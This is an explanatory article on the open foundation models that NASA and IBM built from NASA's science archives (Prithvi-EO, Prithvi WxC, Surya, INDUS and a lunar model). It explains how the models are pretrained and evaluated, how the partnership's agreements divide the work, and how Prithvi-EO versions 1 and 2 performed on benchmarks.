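# NASA and IBM's Open Foundation Models, from Earth Science to the Moon

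## What a foundation model does with a scientific archive

Since 2023, NASA and IBM have trained a series of AI models on NASA's scientific archives and published them for anyone to download. All are foundation models, meaning neural networks that developers train once on a large body of data and then adapt to many tasks. The Earth models share the name Prithvi, the Sanskrit word for the Earth. Prithvi-EO (for "Earth observation") covers the land surface, and Prithvi WxC covers weather and climate. NASA and IBM added Surya, a model of the Sun, in 2025 and the NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model (the "lunar model") in September 2026.

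### Petabytes of data and few labels

In fiscal year 2024, NASA counted just over 150 petabytes of science data in 54,532 datasets. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) Earth science made up 85% of the volume, while planetary science, which includes the Moon, made up less than 3%. The Earth archive grows by about 160 terabytes a day, according to Scott (2026) in *Earth Science Data Systems Updates*. By mid-2026, NASA (2026) put it at over 170 petabytes.

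Very little of this material comes with labels. A label is the answer attached to an observation, such as an outline around the flooded part of an image or the name of the crop growing in a field. Conventional machine learning depends on labels. In *Foundation Models for Generalist Geospatial Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on the first Prithvi model, Jakubik, Roy and colleagues (2023) explain that labelling is expensive because it often requires ground inspection and local knowledge. They add that the resulting models transfer poorly to other places and times, so scientists end up building a new one for each application.

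The archives are far larger than the labelled datasets. The satellite archive behind the first Prithvi model held 3.61 petabytes, while Jakubik and colleagues assembled 805 labelled scenes for mapping wildfire scars. Labels are even scarcer for the Moon. *Multimodal-Multiresolution Foundation Model for Lunar Remote Sensing* (Fraccaro, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026) describes SomBench, a collection of nearly two million bundles of map tiles. The labelled set for irregular mare patches, small volcanic features whose origin scientists still debate, has 130 images.

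A foundation model does most of its learning from unlabelled data, so adapting it to a new task may take fewer labels. In NASA's *Planet in a Program* (2026), Juan Bernabé-Moreno, a director at IBM Research Europe, says detecting floods or burned land worldwide can require as few as 500 examples. Adapting the model to floods still takes labelled floods, and so does checking the result. IBM Research's *AI for seeing the forest — and the trees* therefore overstates the gain when it says foundation models eliminated the weeks to months of work, including labelling, that adding a capability to an older model could take.

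### Pretraining on hidden patches

Pretraining is the first, general stage of training. Here it is self-supervised, which means that the correct answers come from the data themselves. The developers hide part of an observation, the network predicts the hidden part, and the prediction is checked against the true values. Large language models learn in a similar way, by predicting words missing from sentences. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version for images that the Prithvi-EO models use.

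Each image used to train Prithvi-EO-1.0 measures 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel covers a 30-metre square of ground, so the image covers an area about 6.7 km across. Every pixel holds six numbers, which record its brightness in six bands of visible and infrared light.

1. The software cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. That gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, each about 480 metres across and holding 16 × 16 × 6 = 1,536 numbers.
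2. Each patch becomes a token, the unit on which the network operates. A learned matrix converts the 1,536 numbers into a vector of fixed length, and the software adds a code for the patch's position in the image.
3. A random draw removes 75% of the tokens, which leaves 49 visible and 147 hidden.
4. The 49 visible tokens pass through the encoder, the part of the model that turns input data into an internal representation.
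5. A second network, the decoder, receives the encoded tokens together with a placeholder at each of the 147 empty positions. It predicts the pixel values that belong there.
6. The software computes the average squared difference between the predicted and the true values, and adjusts the weights of both networks slightly to reduce it.

Each Prithvi-EO-1.0 sample combined images of the same place from three dates, so the actual count was 588 patches per sample, but the procedure is the same.

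The encoder is a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. In each of its stacked, similar blocks, every token's vector takes in information from the other tokens, in proportions that the network computes from the tokens themselves. This exchange lets the network use the visible patches to predict the hidden ones. If a river enters a hidden patch from the north and leaves it to the east, a good prediction has to include a bend. A network that predicts such cases correctly across thousands of landscapes has learned regularities about rivers, fields and coastlines that nobody labelled.

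Images are redundant, which is why He and colleagues hide three quarters of each one. With only a few patches missing, a network could fill each gap by extending the colours and textures next to it, and would learn little else. Sentences are much denser in information, and BERT, a widely used language model, typically hides only 15% of its input. Hiding so much of the image also saves computing time, because the encoder processes only the remaining quarter of the tokens. He and colleagues found that this could cut pretraining time by a factor of three or more.

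After pretraining, the developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder. The encoder takes a new image with nothing hidden and produces a vector for each patch that reflects the patch's content and surroundings. Later users build on these vectors.

Other models in the series are trained on variations of this task. Prithvi WxC learned to predict present and future states of the atmosphere from partly hidden input, according to *Prithvi-Precip* (2026), which adapts the model to rainfall. The lunar model predicts codes that represent patches, whereas Prithvi-EO predicts pixel values. The lunar model also works with several modalities, or kinds of measurement, such as visible images, elevation and temperature.

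### Adapting the encoder to a task

A scientist can fine-tune the model to map floods by attaching a small new output network, usually called a head, to the pretrained encoder and continuing training on images with the water marked. The main choice is which weights to change.

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights in both the encoder and the head, while freezing the encoder limits training to the head. Low-Rank Adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them.

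Freezing the encoder shows most directly what it learned in pretraining, because its weights cannot change to fit the new task. Full fine-tuning allows all the weights to change, but it requires more computation and can overwrite useful features when there are few labels. LoRA falls between the two in both flexibility and computation.

### Two scores: RMSE and IoU

Where a model predicts a quantity for each pixel, papers often report the root-mean-square error (RMSE). To compute it, take the error at each of the n pixels, square the errors, average them and take the square root:

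RMSE = √( Σ (prediction − truth)² / n )

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far predictions are from the true values, so lower is better. Suppose the true temperatures at four pixels are 10, 12, 14 and 16 °C. A model that predicts 11, 13, 15 and 17 °C is off by 1 °C every time, and its RMSE is 1 °C. Another model predicts 10, 12, 14 and 18 °C, so it is right three times and off by 2 °C once. Its squared errors add up to 4, their average is 1, and the square root of that average gives an RMSE of 1 °C again. Squaring makes large errors count for more than small ones. RMSE has the same unit as the quantity being predicted, so a reader needs to know that quantity's range to interpret it. An error of 1 is modest for a temperature in degrees but too large to be useful for a score that runs from 0 to 1.

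Models that outline something in an image are usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true outline divided by the number in at least one of them. A perfect outline scores 1. Suppose 8 pixels in an image are flooded, and a model marks 10 pixels as flooded, 6 of them correctly. The intersection is 6, the union is 8 + 10 − 6 = 12, and the IoU is 6 / 12 = 0.5.

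Accuracy alone would make this model look better than it is. It misses 2 flooded pixels and wrongly marks 4 dry ones as flooded, so it classifies 94% of the image correctly. A model that never marked any flood would still classify 92% correctly, with an IoU of 0.

Some papers average the IoU over all classes, including the background, which usually gives a higher figure. In the example, dry land has an IoU of 88/94, or 0.94, and the mean of the two classes is 0.72. For their wildfire test, Jakubik and colleagues report 73.62% for the scars alone and 84.84% for the average of scars and unburned land.

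### What a fair test needs

Any such score needs a baseline, an existing model trained on the same task for comparison. Most of the lunar model's baselines were pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. If a model pretrained on lunar data beats them, the reason could equally be the lunar data or the network's design, because the models usually differ in both.

Researchers can separate these explanations with a random-initialisation control, in which they train the same architecture on the same labelled examples but start from random weights instead of the pretrained ones. If both models had suitable training settings, any advantage of the pretrained model comes from pretraining. Kaiming He and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet. A large vision transformer classified 82.5% of the test photographs correctly when trained from scratch and 84.9% with masked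 pretraining.

Comparing a pretrained model with an untrained control sometimes shows that pretraining adds little to the final result. In flood mapping, Jakubik and colleagues measured an IoU of 82.99% for pretrained Prithvi after long fine-tuning and 82.97% for the version without pretraining, although the pretrained model learned faster. Comparing Prithvi only with other models would not have revealed how small the final difference was.

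Scores also vary slightly between runs of an identical set-up, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Fraccaro and colleagues therefore ran each of their main comparisons five times with different random seeds. They report the mean and standard deviation, and they caution against ranking models whose scores differ by less than the standard deviation.

A more serious threat is data leakage, in which test data, or near copies of it, appear in the training data. Researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between settings, and a test set for the final score. If the test set is too similar to the training set, a model can do well by memorizing its training data, and its score will be too high.

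Archives of orbital images are prone to this because the same ground appears in them repeatedly. Suppose someone cuts a long strip of imagry into tiles with a window that moves half a tile at a time. Each tile then shares half its pixels with the next, and a random split will place many of these pairs on opposite sides. The remedy is to split the images by location. In *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024) discarded every pretraining sample that overlapped a validation area. On the Moon, Fraccaro and colleagues assigned whole map zones to training, validation or testing. In Engadget's *NASA and IBM made an AI model for exploring the Moon*, Bernabé-Moreno describes the result as a Moon cut into wedges "like an orange", with the training and testing wedges kept apart.

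### Six steps from archive to release

Jakubik and colleagues' diagram of their framework has three stages: preparing the data and pretraining, fine-tuning, and running the finished model. A model's value also depends on which archive its developers start from, how they test it and what they publish. Adding these decisions to the diagram's three stages makes six steps.

1. Choose the archive. The first Prithvi model used Harmonized Landsat Sentinel-2 (HLS), a NASA product that merges images from American and European satellites, partly because it was large and already had many users.
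2. Prepare the data. This means removing or marking bad observations, drawing a sample in which common landscapes do not crowd out rare ones, and, where there are several kinds of measurement, making them co-registered, so that the same position in every layer shows the same place on the ground.
3. Pretrain the model on the prepared data without labels.
4. Adapt the encoder to particular tasks with small labelled datasets.
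5. Test the adapted models against baselines and a random-initialisation control, on places that were absent from training.
6. Release the weights, and preferably the code and data too, so that others can repeat the adaptation and the tests.

Early choices can undermine later steps. For example, if researchers divide the map carelessly while preparing the data, the test scores will be unreliable no matter how well they choose their baselines.

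NASA's own accounts give different dates for the first release. *Planet in a Program* puts it in late 2023, but NASA's original announcement gives July and was published on 3 August 2023, so July must be right. The date below for Prithvi WxC is that of the paper by Schmude and colleagues, as listed in the references of *Towards a Foundation Model for the Martian Atmosphere* (2026). The month for Prithvi-EO-2.0 comes from *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition* (2025), the day for Surya from Leese (2025), and the day for the lunar model from CP24's *IBM, NASA launch AI model to help map ice, craters on Moon* (2026).

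| Model | Date | Subject | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-EO-1.0 | July 2023 | Land surface | HLS images of the contiguous United States |
| Prithvi WxC | September 2024 (paper) | Weather and climate | MERRA-2, a record of about 40 years of global weather |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | December 2024 | Land surface | HLS images from around the world, 2014–2023 |
| Surya | 20 August 2025 | The Sun | Nine years of images from NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory |
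| Lunar model | 10 September 2026 | The Moon | SomBench, built from data of several lunar orbiters |

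## How NASA and IBM choose subjects and divide the work

The models in the table come from a partnership between IBM's research division and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama. The two sides signed the underlying agreement on 2 November 2022. IBM (2023) announced the partnership on 1 February 2023 as the first use of foundation models on NASA's Earth-observing satellite data.

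### An agreement without payments

NASA and IBM work together under a Space Act agreement. The law that governs NASA allows it to enter into such "other transactions", which are separate from ordinary purchasing contracts and grants. NASA's *Domestic Space Act Agreements Signed After July 31, 2017* (2025) lists an umbrella agreement with IBM on the discovery, access and use of large science datasets, which runs until 2 November 2027. An umbrella agreement sets the general terms, and an annex covers each project.

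NASA classes the agreement as non-reimbursable. Under NASA's *Annex Number SAA8-2233097.2*, which the parties signed in July 2023, no money passes between them and each pays for its own share of the work. The agency's list of agreements values the annex at $844,194. The column heading in an earlier edition, NASA's *List of Active Domestic Space Act Agreements Signed After July 31, 2017* (2022), shows that these figures are estimates of NASA's own resources. Neither list includes IBM's spending.

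Besides its agreement with IBM, NASA signed umbrella agreements under the same title with Amazon Web Services in January 2020 and with Microsoft in August 2021. It valued one annex with Amazon and one with Microsoft at just under $690,000 each.

The IBM agreement has at least two annexes. NASA's *Annex Number SAA8-2233097.1*, from November 2022, covers a language model. The 2023 annex adds a geospatial model, more work on language, and trials of both on IBM's own products. The division of duties is much the same in both:

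- NASA provides the data. In the 2022 annex it also offers staff who can judge whether a dataset is good enough for the purpose, and it undertakes to hold back anything that is not publicly releasable or is subject to export controls.
- IBM develops and trains the models, evaluates them and delivers a final report.
- Both sides agree on the evaluation criteria and publicise the results.

Each side promises only "reasonable efforts", and either can leave an annex with 30 days' written notice. Both documents include open release of the models as an aim.

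The 2023 annex gave IBM six months to complete a preliminary geospatial model. NASA announced the release of the first Prithvi model on 3 August 2023, about three weeks after the last signature. Much of the work was therefore probably done before the annex took effect. The annex expired no later than 12 July 2025, before the release of Surya or the lunar model. Any annex signed for those models after 2024 would be too recent to appear on NASA's list, and its terms could differ.

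### One model for each science division

NASA initially described two Earth science projects, a model trained on Harmonized Landsat Sentinel-2 images and a language model based on Earth science literature. Its current plan is wider. In the 2025 fact sheet *Office of the Chief Science Data Officer*, NASA calls it the "5+1" strategy: a foundation model for each of its five science divisions, plus one large language model for all of them. That office runs the plan and coordinates data and computing across NASA's science programmes. It supplies AI expertise, engineering, infrastructure and training, and looks to industry for partners.

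Prithvi-EO and Prithvi WxC belong to the Earth Science Division, Surya to Heliophysics, and the lunar model to Planetary Science. The series has no model yet for Astrophysics or for Biological and Physical Sciences.

The plan specifies which divisions get a model but not what each model should cover. Planetary Science could have started with Mars, but the developers considered the Moon a timely subject because recent missions had observed it with many kinds of instrument and because NASA has long-term plans to explore it. Fraccaro and colleagues name other planetary bodies as a later step.

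Neither the fact sheet nor the two annexes contain a procedure for choosing subjects. Evidence from the later models suggests that NASA takes the lead. NASA Headquarters assembled the science team for Surya, according to ASDNews' *NASA, IBM's 'Hot' New AI Model Unlocks Secrets of Sun* (2025). Rebekah Dawson-Rigas, an author of the lunar paper, works at NASA Headquarters and represented the Planetary Science Division on the team that drew up Fox and Murphy's *NASA Science Mission Directorate's Strategy for Data Management and Computing* (2026). IBM can still effectively veto a subject, at least under the 2023 annex, because it pays for its own work and can withdraw.

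Giving every division a model spreads the benefits across NASA science, but it is a less effective way to choose the fields where a foundation model would help most. That depends on how much usable data a field has and how many of its problems lack enough labels. The divisions differ greatly in how much data they have, with Earth science holding most of NASA's archive and planetary science a very small share.

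### INDUS, the language models

INDUS, a family of language models for scientific text, is the "plus one" in the strategy. In the 2022 annex, IBM agreed to train a model that could classify keywords and answer questions, using NASA's Earth and geoscience data and other public material. Westfair Online reported that an early goal was a searchable collection drawn from nearly 300,000 Earth science articles. The 2023 annex extended the training data to several sciences and added tasks such as recognising the names of things in a text and how they relate to one another.

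The developers trained INDUS on selected scientific writing from Earth science, biology, physics, heliophysics, planetary science and astrophysics. Its core model learned by predicting hidden words, much as Prithvi-EO learned by predicting hidden image patches. INDUS is mainly for search and does not work as a chatbot. It converts a question and a set of documents into vectors, and a search system returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. A search for "solar eruptions" can therefore find a paper that uses only the term "coronal mass ejections". The family includes smaller versions for uses that need speed or have limited computing power.

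A scientist might use INDUS to find the right dataset or paper, and then use Prithvi or Surya to analyse the observations.

### Who does the work

At NASA, the work centres on the Interagency Implementation and Advanced Concepts Team (IMPACT) at Marshall. Many of its collaborators work nearby at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. The lunar paper has 22 authors with ten affiliations among them. Four authors have two each, so the numbers below add up to 26.

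| Affiliation | Authors of the lunar paper |
|---|---|
| IBM Research | 7 |
| University of Alabama in Huntsville | 6 |
| NASA Marshall Space Flight Center | 3 |
| NASA Goddard Space Flight Center | 3 |
| SETI Institute | 2 |
| NASA Ames Research Center | 1 |
| NASA Headquarters | 1 |
| Universities Space Research Association | 1 |
| University of Maryland, Baltimore County | 1 |
| Howard University | 1 |

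Seven of the 22 had already worked on the first Prithvi paper, three of them at IBM and four in Huntsville. This core group has moved from one subject to another, while the specialists have changed. The lunar specialists include Michael Barker of Goddard, who led the 2016 paper on one of the elevation maps used to train the model.

Surya follows the same pattern. ASDNews lists a science team from four universities, the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas, the SETI Institute and several parts of NASA. Andrés Muñoz-Jaramillo, a solar scientist at SwRI, led the outside scientists. They adapted the solar data for the model and validated an application for predicting solar activity, according to SwRI (2025).

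Broadly, IBM supplies most of the modelling, NASA and Huntsville supply the data and much of the science, and other institutes add specialist knowledge. These roles overlap. On the lunar paper, eleven authors share equal credit: five from IBM, three from the University of Alabama in Huntsville and three from other institutions. Its two contacts are Paolo Fraccaro of IBM and Sujit Roy, who works for both the university and Marshall.

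Computing power has also come from outside NASA and IBM. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany provided the supercomputer used to train Prithvi-EO-2.0. Fraccaro and colleagues used 16 Nvidia H100 processors for the lunar model but do not say who owned them. The final training run took 1,100 processor-hours, or just under three days on those processors. That figure excludes earlier runs and data preparation.

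NASA supported the lunar work through Award No. 80MSFC25M0084, where "MSFC" stands for Marshall Space Flight Center. Fraccaro and colleagues do not state the recipient or amount, so it is unclear how NASA and IBM split the cost.

### What each side gains

NASA gets IBM's help building models on its archives, and more people use its data as a result. IBM Research reports a surge in users of the Harmonized Landsat Sentinel-2 images since the Prithvi models appeared. It also cites a NASA estimate that these models have indirectly created $36 million in economic value by making the archives easier to use. IBM Research does not explain how NASA reached that figure, so it is hard to give it much weight.

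IBM gains access to the people who know NASA's data well, and a prominent demonstration of its technology. In the 2023 annex, IBM agreed to run the models on watsonx.ai, its commercial AI platform, and to train NASA staff to use it. It also planned to adapt the models to its own AI chip and measure their speed and energy efficiency there. IBM gains little exclusive data, because the 2022 annex limits NASA to providing material that it could release to anyone.

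In 2026 NASA gave a Group Achievement Award to the engineers and scientists at IBM, NASA and more than a dozen research universities who developed the partnership's models, including INDUS. NASA is one of the two partners, so the award is not an independent assessment of the programme.

### Building alone or holding a competition

Fox and Murphy identify two obstacles to NASA building such models with its own staff and computers. The need for data science and AI specialists is growing faster than NASA can recruit them, hire contractors or set up Space Act agreements. Demand for NASA's supercomputers also exceeds their capacity, and the agency allocates time on them largely in order of application. The lunar model's final run was short, which suggests that the shortage of people matters more than the shortage of computers for a model of this size.

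Fox and Murphy also warn that proprietary AI tools can lock NASA into one supplier and expose it to rising costs. They recommend that the agency develop open-source frameworks with checks designed for science. The trials on IBM's platform and chip are a step towards the kind of dependence they warn about. Publishing the models means that NASA and everyone else could continue to use Prithvi or the lunar model if IBM withdrew, but it would not give NASA the staff to build the next one.

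Another weakness is that the developers test their own models. Under the 2023 annex, IBM uses criteria agreed with NASA to evaluate the models it has trained. The group that built the Moon model also assembled the test tasks and ran the comparison. Such a team knows its data well, but it makes many small decisions that can favour its own model. Outside scientists can check the results only after the release.

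NASA is also trying funding by open competition, which would bring in other teams and ideas from the start. In January 2026 it invited proposals for foundational AI research for Moon and Mars exploration, as element C.12 of ROSES-2025, its annual call for research in the space and Earth sciences. According to Govly's *NASA Solicitation for Foundational AI Research Supporting Moon and Mars Exploration* (2026), companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies could apply, including foreign ones, though with restrictions on work with Chinese entities. Proposals were due by 28 April 2026. NASA expected most awards to be grants, typically for three years.

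Competition lets NASA choose between rival proposals and lets researchers outside the partnership suggest their own problems and methods. But separate grants can produce separate models that nobody combines or maintains. Fox and Murphy already see this at NASA, where several independent efforts to develop AI models risk duplicating one another. They recommend a single programme that would develop open foundation models for use across the divisions and document how scientists validated them. The partnership with IBM is closer to that recommendation than a set of three-year grants would be, if the validation is thorough.

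C.12 will not settle the matter soon. The lunar model came out less than five months after the deadline for proposals, and three-year projects would finish in 2029 at the earliest. Funded teams may also build on the lunar model, since they can download it, and their results would then depend partly on both approaches.

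## The land surface: Prithvi-EO

NASA and IBM started with the Earth's land surface. Prithvi-EO-1.0 has 100 million parameters (adjustable weights) and learned from images of the contiguous United States. Prithvi-EO-2.0 followed in December 2024 with up to 600 million parameters and images from around the world. The method changed little between the two versions, so the effects of the extra data and size are easier to see.

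### Four satellites, one archive

Landsat 8 and 9, run by NASA and the US Geological Survey, photograph the land at 30 metres per pixel on a 16-day cycle. Europe's Sentinel-2A and Sentinel-2B record details of 10 to 20 metres and repeat their coverage every five days. Clouds spoil many of these images, so tracking a growing crop takes as many passes as possible. Harmonized Landsat Sentinel-2 (HLS) combines images from the two pairs of satellites into one series, with an observation about every two to three days. Jakubik and colleagues trace HLS to a 2016 assessment in which US federal agencies asked for more frequent Landsat-type images.

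The satellites carry different cameras and take images under different atmospheric conditions, so their raw images are not directly comparable. The HLS software removes the effect of the atmosphere, marks clouds and their shadows, and aligns the images, as *Geospatial foundation models for image analysis* (2024) explains. Each pixel then holds surface reflectance, the fraction of sunlight that the ground reflects in a given band. The Sentinel-2 images lose some detail because HLS converts all images to 30 metres per pixel.

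HLS offers 15 bands, but some exist on only one of the two types of satellite. Both versions of Prithvi-EO use six bands that the two satellite types share: blue, green, red, one in the near infrared and two in the shortwave infrared. The infrared bands matter for the tasks that follow because healthy leaves strongly reflect near-infrared light, water absorbs it, and burnt ground stands out in the shortwave infrared.

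### Sampling the landscape

HLS divides the land into about 18,000 square tiles, each 109.8 km across. Training on every tile at every date would waste computing time, since most deserts look alike and most fields change little from week to week. A random sample would be smaller but still consist mostly of common landscapes.

For version 1, Jakubik and colleagues used climate as a stand-in for landscape. They divided the contiguous United States into 20 regions by temperature and rainfall records from 1980 to 2022 and sampled evenly across them. All the images came from a single year.

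Szwarcman and colleagues used maps of land cover and ecological regions to select tiles for version 2. For each type of land cover, they drew 100 tiles at random from the 500 with the highest share of it. They added 1,000 tiles that together cover about 60% of the world's urban area, and another 1,000 with an unusually even mixture of land types. They also checked the selection against a list of 846 ecological regions, of which 68 were too small to include. After quality checks, 3,028 tiles remained for training and 163 for validation. The team deliberately departed from the real proportions of the Earth's surface. Their selection has less desert and open sea than the full archive, and more farmland, because farmland tends to surround the cities they oversampled.

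HLS supplies a cloud mask with every image. For version 1, the team cut each tile into windows of the training size, measured how much of each window was cloudy or missing, and listed the windows that were clear and complete enough. The published limits for version 2 are 1% missing pixels in any band and 20% cloud. Clear skies are more common in dry places, so filtering out cloudy images can bring back the bias that the choice of tiles removed. Szwarcman and colleagues therefore allowed at most ten samples from any one location.

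Each sample in version 2 is a sequence of four images of the same place, taken one to six months apart between 2014 and 2023. The spacing ensures that the images differ, usually because the season has changed. Version 2 has 4.2 million samples, up from about 250,000 in version 1, which had three images per sample.

How the data are stored also affects training time. In version 1, each sample's three dates and six bands were in separate files, so a batch of 128 samples required opening 128 × 3 × 6 = 2,304 files. Jakubik and colleagues copied the selected windows into a format designed for reading many pieces at once. On eight processors, this cut one pass through the data from 690 to 381 seconds.

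### Patches in space and time

Both versions are masked autoencoders, trained to fill in hidden patches. The original masked autoencoder handles single photographs, but Prithvi-EO needs patches and position codes that also account for time.

A three-dimensional patch spans height, width and time. Video models often let a patch cover several frames, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Satellite images may be months apart, so each Prithvi-EO patch covers only one date. The encoder connects the dates by combining information from the tokens of all the images. If a field is hidden in June, the network can use the surrounding fields in June and the same field in April.

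The input to the 600-million-parameter model consists of four images of 224 by 224 pixels, and its patches measure 14 by 14 pixels.

1. Each image has 224 / 14 = 16 patches along each side, or 16 × 16 = 256 in all.
2. Four images give 4 × 256 = 1,024 tokens.
3. Each token starts as 14 × 14 × 6 = 1,176 reflectance values.

During pretraining, the version 1 encoder processed only 147 of the 588 tokens in each sample, and the rest were hidden. During fine-tuning, no tokens are hidden, and the encoder relates every token to every other one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, from about 346,000 in version 1 to 1.05 million in the largest version 2 model. Adding a fifth image to each sample would raise the version 2 figure to 1.64 million. Szwarcman and colleagues chose four images as a compromise between the amount of computation and coverage of the seasons.

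The encoder has no built-in sense of order, so each token carries a code for its position. For a position pos and a code of length D, the entries are

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/D))

PE(pos, 2i + 1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/D))

where i runs from 0 upwards. Entries with a small i change quickly from one position to the next and separate neighbours, while those with a large i change slowly and separate distant positions. The software computes one such code for the row, one for the column and one for the image's place in the sequence, and combines the three.

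That code gives an image's position in the sequence, such as second of four, but not its date or location. A bare brown field could be normal in one month or country and a sign of drought in another. Version 2 can therefore also take in the year, day of the year, latitude and longitude, which it encodes with the same sine and cosine formulas. It adds the result to every token, using one learned weight for time and another for location. Many users lack this information, so during training the software left out each kind at random 10% of the time. Models trained this way have "TL", for time and location, at the end of their names.

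| | Prithvi-EO-1.0 | Prithvi-EO-2.0, 300M | Prithvi-EO-2.0, 600M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million | 600 million |
| Training samples | About 250,000 | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| Passes through the data | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Nvidia A100 processors | Up to 64 | 80 | 240 |
| Processor-hours | Not published | About 21,000 | About 58,000 |

IBM trained version 1 on its watsonx platform. Each version 2 training run took ten to eleven days. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power, and Szwarcman and colleagues needed only one processor for each experiment.

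### What version 1 achieved

Jakubik and colleagues tested version 1 on mapping floods, wildfire scars and crops, and on filling gaps left by clouds. The flood test was demanding because its images covered 11 floods on six continents at a resolution of 10 metres, whereas the model had been pretrained only on images of the United States at 30 metres.

Pretraining clearly shortened training on the flood task. The pretrained model overtook a standard vision transformer after 25 passes through the labelled data, while the same network with random starting weights needed 55. The final scores were almost identical. Cutting the labelled images from 252 to 126 also made little difference, and the IoU stayed above 80% on average with close to 90% fewer labels. However, the trials with fewer labels used only the pretrained model, so it is unclear how much of the saving in labels came from pretraining.

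On wildfire scars, pretraining raised Prithvi's final IoU from 72.26% to 73.62%. Jakubik and colleagues also compared Prithvi with a U-Net-based network, which scored 71.01%. U-Nets, a long-established type of network for outlining things in images, shrink the image step by step to capture context, then enlarge it while reusing the finer detail from earlier steps. Prithvi beat this baseline by 2.61 points, but it led by 1.25 points even without pretraining, so pretraining accounts for only about half of the advantage. The baseline also ran with standard settings, and more tuning might have improved it.

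Prithvi-EO-1.0 had no meaningful lead over a U-Net in the crop test, which had 13 classes of crop and land cover across the United States. Jakubik and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.426 for Prithvi and 0.420 for the U-Net, and consider the two equal. However, the U-Net scores higher in nine of the 13 classes in their results, and its class scores average 0.453, so its published mean appears to be wrong. The version 2 paper gives 42.7% for Prithvi-EO-1.0 and 42.6% for a U-Net on the same dataset.

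Prithvi's clearest success was filling gaps left by clouds. After fine-tuning on 400 examples, it reconstructed the hidden ground better than a specialised image-generating network trained on all 6,231. The task closely resembles pretraining, where masking hides parts of an image much as clouds do.

### What more data and parameters added

Szwarcman and colleagues compared version 2 with six other Earth-observation models on GEO-Bench, a public collection of 12 datasets. Half of the datasets involve classifying whole images and half involve outlining things within them, on subjects from brick kilns to cattle. For each model and dataset, the team made ten attempts to find good training settings, then did ten runs with the best ones. Averaging the published scores over all 12 datasets gives the following results for some of the models.

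| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-EO-1.0 | 100 million | 69.9 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | 100 million | 72.2 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0-TL | 300 million | 73.8 |
| DOFA | 300 million | 74.0 |
| DeCUR | 25 million | 74.7 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0-TL | 600 million | 75.6 |

The two 100-million-parameter models have the same architecture, so the 2.3-point gain between them comes from the new pretraining, mainly its larger, global dataset. The 600-million-parameter model gains another 3.4 points over the smaller version 2 model. Together, these gains make up the 8% relative improvement reported in the paper.

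Prithvi-EO-2.0's lead over all six rivals depends on its largest model. DeCUR, with 25 million parameters, did better on average than the Prithvi model with 300 million. One of the 600-million-parameter Prithvi models came first on six of the 12 datasets, and rivals came first on the rest. Prithvi's biggest win was on South African crops, where time of year matters, while DeCUR was best at spotting cattle in detailed aerial photographs. The comparison was not perfectly even because, for outlining tasks, DeCUR and the other convolutional networks used a different output network from the transformers.

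Specialists in each field then chose and ran practical tasks. The table gives the best Prithvi-EO-2.0 result and the strongest conventional baseline. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. R² is the proportion of the variation in a quantity that the predictions explain.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Prithvi-EO-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
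| Landslides, 3,799 training images | Mean IoU | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| Landslides, about 50 training images | Mean IoU | 59.7% | 67.0% |
| Severity of burns, western US | Mean IoU | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Crops, US | Mean IoU | 42.6% | 50.7% |
| Crops, France | Mean IoU | 52.9% | 53.4% |
| Land cover, Europe | F1 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Carbon uptake by plants | R² | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Forest biomass, Finland | RMSE (lower is better) | 27.49 | 33.40 |

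The landslide results fit the usual argument for foundation models, that they help most when labels are scarce. Prithvi's lead is under one point with thousands of labelled images and over seven points with 50. Its lead on European land cover also grows, from 3.4 points with all the labels to 7.3 with one sixteenth of them. In France, the lead is about 0.5 points with either all the labels or a tenth of them.

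The model also estimates how much carbon plants absorb at 37 measuring towers, and IBM Research describes it as 20% more accurate than traditional AI methods. That figure matches the comparison with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, when XGBoost isn't given the vegetation indices that specialists usually supply. But the gain in R² is about 8% over ResNet18, an ordinary image network given the same inputs as Prithvi.

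Prithvi was less accurate at estimating biomass than the best network, which used radar from the Sentinel-1 satellites as well as optical images. Radar penetrates the canopy and responds to trunks and branches, while optical cameras record only the top layer. Adding radar to Prithvi raised its error from 33.40 to 36.48, apparently because radar differs too much from its pretraining data. Fine-tuning on only 348 images, a twentieth of the total, raised the error to 38.06.

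Version 2 also improved on version 1 for floods and wildfire scars, but the flood comparison depends heavily on the set-up. Szwarcman and colleagues measured a water IoU of 79.6% for version 1 and 83.1% for the best version 2 model, with a limit of 50 passes through the data. A year earlier, Jakubik and colleagues had reached about 83% with version 1 after 500 passes, with or without pretraining. They used a different output network and image size, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that training version 1 for longer could close most of the gap. The result tables for version 2 don't include the same network trained from random weights, so they don't show what its much more compute-intensive pretraining contributed.

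### Comparisons with newer models

*GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models on 19 datasets, with full fine-tuning and five repeated runs. Several developers of Prithvi-EO-2.0 co-wrote the paper, so the comparison is not independent. The 600-million-parameter version of Prithvi-EO-2.0 came fifth on the core set of tasks, behind an Earth model called Clay and three networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. On tasks that need bands beyond visible light, it came second to TerraMind, a model by IBM and the European Space Agency. It came eighth on images finer than 10 metres per pixel.

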